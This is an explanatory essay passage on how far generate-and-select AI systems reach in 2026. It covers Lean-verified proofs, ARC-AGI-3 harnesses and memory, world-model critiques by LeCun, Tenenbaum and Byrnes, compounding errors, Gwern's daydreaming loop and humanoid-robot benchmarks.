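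The checking was far more open. Alpöge published the entire proof in Lean, in about 175,000 files, so anyone with enough computing power could run it. Reviewers also had to confirm that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. They could compare it with a formal statement of the hypothesis that Loeffler and Stoll had already written for Lean's public library, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its library declared full confidence in the proof within a day.

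### How far an exact check reaches

Number theorists had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These results are strong evidence that systems that generate and check proofs can go beyond what human experts have achieved. They are much weaker evidence of general ability, because Lean can check an answer only after someone has stated the question exactly.

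Even in mathematics, people get such statements wrong. h1 "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, because the formal version left out a condition. AlphaProof Nexus found proofs for two Erdős problems whose statements used the wrong definition of density. In both cases Lean checked the proofs correctly, and people had to notice that the theorem was not the one they meant. In November 2026 an internal Claude model proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic checked that proof with Lean and a second, independently written checker. Using two programs makes an undetected mistake in the logic less likely, but neither can check whether the formal statement captures everything in the paper.

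Exact checks extend beyond pure mathematics. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that writes a proof, checks it and fixes the errors in a loop. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. The run took about 16 days, and nobody intervened after starting it. Here too, the statements to be proved already existed. A proof checker can't test whether customers will find software easy to use.

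Much of a mathematician's own work also can't be checked exactly. Alpöge couldn't have used Lean in October to confirm that Stepanov's method was the right place to start. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis in August, when it worked without a mathematician, but that doesn't show that the guidance was essential, since the model may have improved in the meantime. Anthropic would need to run the same model with and without the guidance to find out.

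Lean also can't check how well a proof is explained. Alpöge had Claude write out the Riemann proof in ordinary language, got more than 250,000 pages, and decided not to publish them. He has promised to write a proper account himself. According to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*, several specialists had run the Lean version without error soon after the release, but none had yet understood the proof. Impagliazzo would have preferred a person to refute his hypothesis. He told the news agency AFP, in an interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led to the solution, which is often worth more than the solution itself.

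## Abilities that critics say the design lacks

Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because people have already stated the question exactly. Most questions in life haven't been stated that way, yet people still learn unfamiliar jobs and decide which problems are worth their time. Some researchers argue that a language model in a selection loop lacks abilities these activities require, and that generating more candidates won't supply them.

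### Planning with a model of the world

Yann LeCun doesn't object to search. In the conversation between LeCun and Manyika, he says an intelligent machine needs one component to check a proposed answer and another to look for the best one. But he calls sampling token sequences and rating them a "very primitive" form of search, because it searches through words. He thinks people search through something more abstract, using a world model, an internal model that predicts what will follow from a situation and an action:

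predicted next state = P(current state, action)

Applying the predictor P repeatedly gives the expected result of a series of actions. A planner can then look for the series whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun said in April that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions.

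Deciding what to predict is the hard part. A language model can give every possible next word a probability because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail, such as the exact flutter of each leaf, is unpredictable anyway. Scientists avoid this problem by choosing which details to ignore. The ideal gas law, for example, relates a gas's pressure to its temperature, volume and quantity without tracking individual molecules.

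LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains a network to make this choice. An encoder turns what the system observes into a list of numbers, its representation. A predictor then tries to work out the representation of what comes next, and training reduces

error = distance between P(encoder(now), action) and encoder(next)

The encoder can leave out the leaves, so the predictor never has to predict how they move. But the encoder could also reduce the error to zero by outputting the same numbers for every input. Researchers call this collapse, and they have to design the training to prevent it.

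Planning of this kind is itself generate-and-select only if the planner chooses among candidate actions. Suppose a robot has to slide a block 10 centimetres, and its world model predicts that a push of strength 3 will move the block 6 centimetres. The planner could calculate how the distance changes with the push and correct the strength to 5. Like the dart player, it would improve one candidate without rejecting any. It could instead use generate-and-select, trying 1,000 random pushes in the model and keeping the best.

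In 2025, Mido Assran and other colleagues of LeCun at Meta used the second method in V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To control a robot arm, it sampled hundreds of possible movements and predicted the representation each would lead to. It kept the movements whose predicted representations were closest to that of a picture of the goal, then sampled new ones near them. MuZero had earlier searched inside a learned model, also without reconstructing the pictures on the screen. A world model can therefore be added to the design as a new part, giving the selector predicted consequences to judge instead of only the wording of a plan.

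### Tenenbaum's case for world models before language

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at M.I.T., similarly concludes in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that intelligence starts with brains built to model the world and make good guesses about it, and that language later extends this ability. Mice have no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, yet they can handle objects and find their way in unfamiliar situations, as young children can before they talk. Tenenbaum thinks companies that start from patterns in text are working backwards, which would explain why their systems' abilities are so uneven. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly answered every question on the AIME, a high school math competition, but less than 75% of those in a contest for third and fourth graders.

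His best evidence comes from judgements about everyday physics. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Tenenbaum built a model that reconstructs a tower of blocks from a picture and simulates the next few moments in a rough physics engine, like those in video games. Its predictions about which towers would fall closely matched people's. Without further training, it could also judge whether bumping a table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. In January 2025, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues reported that language models with vision could name the blocks' colours but didn't match people's judgements of stability. The models in that comparison are now well over two years old. The comparison also measured resemblance to people, so a model would have scored worse for judging towers more accurately than people do.

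Tenenbaum's proposed alternative, the "model synthesis architecture", still uses a language model for generation. It builds a small world model for each question. Suppose the system is told that Sam and Kay beat Val and Gale in a canoe race, and is asked how strong Sam is. It translates the facts into code, proposes factors that might matter, such as strength and effort, and writes a short program that simulates races. It then works out which simulated situations fit the result.

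A simplified version shows how this last step works. Suppose each person is equally likely to be strong or weak, the team with more strong members wins, and a coin toss settles ties. In 1,000 imagined races, Sam and Kay win about 500. Sam is strong in about 344 of those, so the chance that Sam is strong rises from 50% to 69%. The program generates possibilities and rejects those that contradict the facts, but it keeps all the rest instead of picking one, so the result also reflects how uncertain the answer is.

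Tenenbaum reports that a prototype came closer to people's judgements than a language model reasoning in words did, especially after people added unexpected facts, such as that one competitor had taken an energy drink. This is an early result from one kind of problem. If it generalises, the design lacks a simulator between the generator and the selector, and a language model can write one.

### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

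ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, tests this fairly directly. According to Chollet (2026), players have to build an internal model of how each game works. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an AI system receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions at each step, but no list of objects.

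The ARC-AGI-3 results from spring 2026 supported the critics: GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts and described one common failure, "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model saw what a button did but still misunderstood the game.

Zeng and colleagues then got far better results from models of this generation without changing their weights. Their harness, Schema, works roughly like this:

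1. The model decides which shapes on the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes the rules of the game as a program.
3. The harness tests the program's predictions against the recorded moves.
4. The model plans inside the program, acts, and revises the rules if the game does something unexpected.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Schema. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99% with Schema. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score, so the true results partly determined which runs these figures include. Other systems on ARC Prize's community leaderboard worked similarly. Sergey Rodionov's agent, which also wrote and tested a Python model of each game, scored 99.0% for $400.

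These harnesses generate and test theories of the game before choosing moves. Checking a theory against past moves is useful but fallible, since wrong rules can fit everything that has happened so far. The harness also has to work across different games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

By September, GPT-6 Astra was building such models without being given this procedure. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact algebra of its own. In another harness, where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra was a better generator than earlier models, and it did much of what people had previously built into harnesses. Averaged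 over levels, it used 51.7% fewer actions than the typical person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people.

Some of the progress on these games may come from practice with similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, raised the official record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. But The Decoder reports that it improved much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. When one of those games combined its rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor.

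The results show that language models can build world models and plan with them. They don't refute LeCun's argument about video, because every ARC-AGI-3 game follows fixed rules that a short program can reproduce exactly, and nobody can write such a program for a crowded street.

### Errors that add up

LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. A LessWrong post, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, sets out the reasoning before disputing it. If a model has a chance e of making a mistake at each step, and can't undo its mistakes, then

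chance of getting n steps right = (1 − e)^n

If each step in an answer has a 99% chance of being correct, independent of the others, the chance that all 1,000 steps are correct is about 4 in 100,000. Halving the error rate per step only doubles the number of steps an answer can have with the same chance of success.

A commenter on the post replied that models can notice and correct wrong answers in their own reasoning. The chance of being wrong can therefore fall as the text gets longer, which the formula doesn't allow. The table shows how much it helps to repair some mistakes before they do harm, if each step has a 1% chance of a mistake.

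| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance that 1,000 steps end well |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

The defenders of LeCun's argument had a better point about how a model learns to correct its mistakes. Chess books don't contain false statements that the queen has been captured when it is still on the board. A model trained only to imitate such books has seen few examples of that mistake, so if it makes one, it may carry on as if the statement were true. One defender said that the problem comes from pure imitation, not from writing one token at a time. The defender thought a model would need a vast supply of its own mistakes with corrections, and doubted that anyone could ever collect them. Reinforcement learning has since provided a good substitute, because the model practises on its own attempts, including those that went wrong and recovered.

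A subtler objection is that a model's text drifts away from what people would write. If the model differs slightly from human writers at every word, the probability that a person would have written the whole text shrinks exponentially with its length. If the difference is 0.01 per word in natural-log probability, a 1,000-word text is about 22,000 times less probable than typical human writing. But this doesn't make the text wrong, since a person with an unusual style can also write sensible texts that nobody else would have written.

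Mistakes that aren't independent can also be worse than the formula implies. Another commenter asked an early ChatGPT model where a rook stood. It answered wrongly nine times in ten when the description named the empty squares, but correctly six times in ten when the description said only that there were three empty squares. If the wording causes the mistake, it may also affect the check.

By late 2026, long chains of steps are no obstacle in themselves. A proof with 175,000 files couldn't exist if errors just accumulated. But the proof checker Lean rejected every invalid step in that proof, whereas in most work a model has to catch its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues showed how often earlier models changed right answers to wrong ones when trying to correct them. Such work needs a generator that recovers well from errors and, where possible, an outside check. Generating more answers in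 full helps much less, since at a success rate of 4 in 100,000, an even chance of one success would take about 16,000 answers.

### Learning from experience

Once a company releases a language model, its weights normally stay fixed. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen compares such models to people with amnesia who can't form new memories, and notes that no such person is known to have produced a major new idea. LeCun argues that companies can't train a model in advance for every question, since there will always be unusual ones they didn't think of.

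A model can also learn without changing its weights, by keeping a record of what has happened and reading it before it acts. On ARC-AGI-3, models score far higher when the harness preserves their earlier reasoning as well as their notes. The September scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, and the others come from Faisal's report of the results released on 4 December.

| Model | With notes only | With earlier reasoning preserved |
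|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not listed |

Memory helped an older model as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with preserved reasoning, roughly three times its earlier score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol now solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests.

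In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, more reasoning within the same loop was a poor substitute for memory. With notes only, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting. When it could reuse its earlier work, it scored 96.7% and 98.6% on the same settings.

None of this required changing a model's weights, but doing so can help smaller models. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the three best entries in the 2025 contest used test-time training, which briefly retrains a network on each puzzle's examples. On the community leaderboard, one ARC-AGI-3 agent carried learned weights from game to game and scored 63.1% in May 2026, when leading models alone were still below 1%. Within two months, agents that kept written records and programs scored 99%.

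A written record can hold most of what matters in a game because a game is short. A surgeon or a company founder learns over years, and much of what they learn is hard to write down. Steven Byrnes, whose model of the brain has a thought generator that never stops learning, bases his case against language models on this kind of learning. To him, general intelligence is the ability to figure out things you don't know how to do. Exams test this poorly because they mostly reward existing knowledge. His preferred test is to write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue, with no human help.

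Byrnes imagines people as limited as current AI systems. They could do parts of a project, but angels would have to keep assigning tasks and keeping the project on track. He suspects that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that companies compensate with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. He expects researchers to find a different method that needs far less of both. In his own model, the brain proposes thoughts and judges them, so he objects to the generator and how it learns, not to selection.

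Others reply that figuring things out may itself be a skill that a network can learn from varied enough training. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but mostly wrong. Astra's results are some evidence against him, since it had to figure out games it had never seen, but they fall far short of his test because a game has a definite end and quick feedback. A good memory seems to be the main addition a fixed model needs for tasks that take hours, but for skills that take years, the weights may have to keep changing, which would mean giving up the fixed generator that the strong claim assumes.

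### Choosing the question

*LLM Daydreaming* started from a puzzle. By 2025, tens of millions of people had used language models seriously, yet no model seemed to have made a major breakthrough. Besides amnesia, Gwern suspected that models lacked the idle thought that gives people ideas about things they weren't working on. The proposed remedy is a loop that runs in the background:

1. A program picks two items at random from a large store of facts and ideas.
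2. A generator model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A critic model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where they can combine with other items.

The loop wouldn't run out of pairs to try soon. A store of 10,000 items contains about 50 million pairs, and each new idea adds about 10,000 more. But most pairs yield nothing useful, and Gwern guesses from the human example that the background search might cost up to 20 times as much as the work users ask for. Few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight, but a company might pay it once and train cheaper models on the results.

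This remedy is still generate-and-select, with the selected ideas stored for later rounds, so the critic has to be very accurate. Suppose one pair in 100,000 gives a valuable idea, and the critic accepts all of these but also 0.1% of the rest. From 50 million pairs, the store gains about 500 good ideas and 50,000 bad ones, and later rounds build on both. Gwern recognises the danger that such a search will find bad ideas that the critic wrongly accepts, and asks whether an outside judge would have to approve the ideas first.

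The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can make breakthroughs, and they came without a daydreaming loop. But people chose those problems. People also chose the problem in another recent case, when a system using Gemini 4 Carbon proved the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's conjecture, that eight smaller copies of a convex solid are enough to cover it. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) says the AI needed very little human participation, though mathematicians had known of the problem since 1957. The article also reports that Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, thinks AI systems still don't formulate their own scientific problems.

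A model working on a long proof repeatedly chooses what to try to prove next, so the criticism that the design cannot choose its own questions is too strong if it includes smaller questions. The model can evaluate those choices by whether they help with the larger problem. Choosing the larger problem requires a sense of what would be interesting or important to know, which no quick test can measure.

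As a partial criterion for choosing what to investigate, LeCun suggests that a system could estimate how reliable its predictions are, then try the actions whose results it is least sure of. Babies of about eight months seem to do something like this when they keep dropping toys from a high chair, and they are fascinated by a balloon that floats. A system that simply looked for surprises might stare at television static forever, because it can never predict the next pattern. A JEPA might avoid this by leaving the static out of its representation. Even so, the goal of reducing uncertainty gives a scientist no way to judge whether a cure for malaria matters more than the arrangement of pebbles on a beach.

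LeCun expects people to keep setting the direction for a long time, as a supervisor does for doctoral students, mainly because they will want the systems to serve human purposes. On that view, the systems don't pose their own questions partly because people choose the questions for them. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, may provide better evidence about the systems' ability. Faisal says it will have tasks that require new ideas. For now, the systems seem to lack a selector that can judge the worth of a question, though people also often disagree about which questions are worthwhile.

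### Acting in the physical world

At Brown, LeCun called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". A test that Artificial Analysis published in November 2026 gives that claim some support. Nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model had five practice runs per task, could save instructions for itself, and then faced altered rooms and lighting.

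All nine models moved the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, also played a toy piano and completed 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in the rack. The robot lifted boxes onto a shelf only by squeezing them between its palms. "Helpless" is therefore an exaggeration, but the models were very poor at grasping, which most children do easily.

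Some of this weakness comes from the tools the model uses to control the robot. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then gave it tools to adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, taking a median of 4 minutes, and its average computing cost fell from $164 to $13. So better controls can help a great deal without a better generator, at least in a simple task.

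Driverless cars show that machines can act safely in a complicated physical setting. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with human driving in the same cities, and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Self-driving systems commonly predict what nearby road users will do, generate possible paths for the car and score them, which is generate-and-select with a world model. But they also rely on special sensors and an enormous amount of driving data. LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, so even excellent driving by a machine does not answer his question about efficient learning.

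Physical action mostly requires new parts, such as fast controllers and predictors trained on touch and movement as well as text. More attempts are a poor substitute. A program can discard 99 bad answers and lose only computing time, but a robot's attempts have consequences, so it has to reject a bad movement before making it. When Artificial Analysis gave the robot a breakable dish and told the nine models that it was fragile, seven of them broke it at least once.
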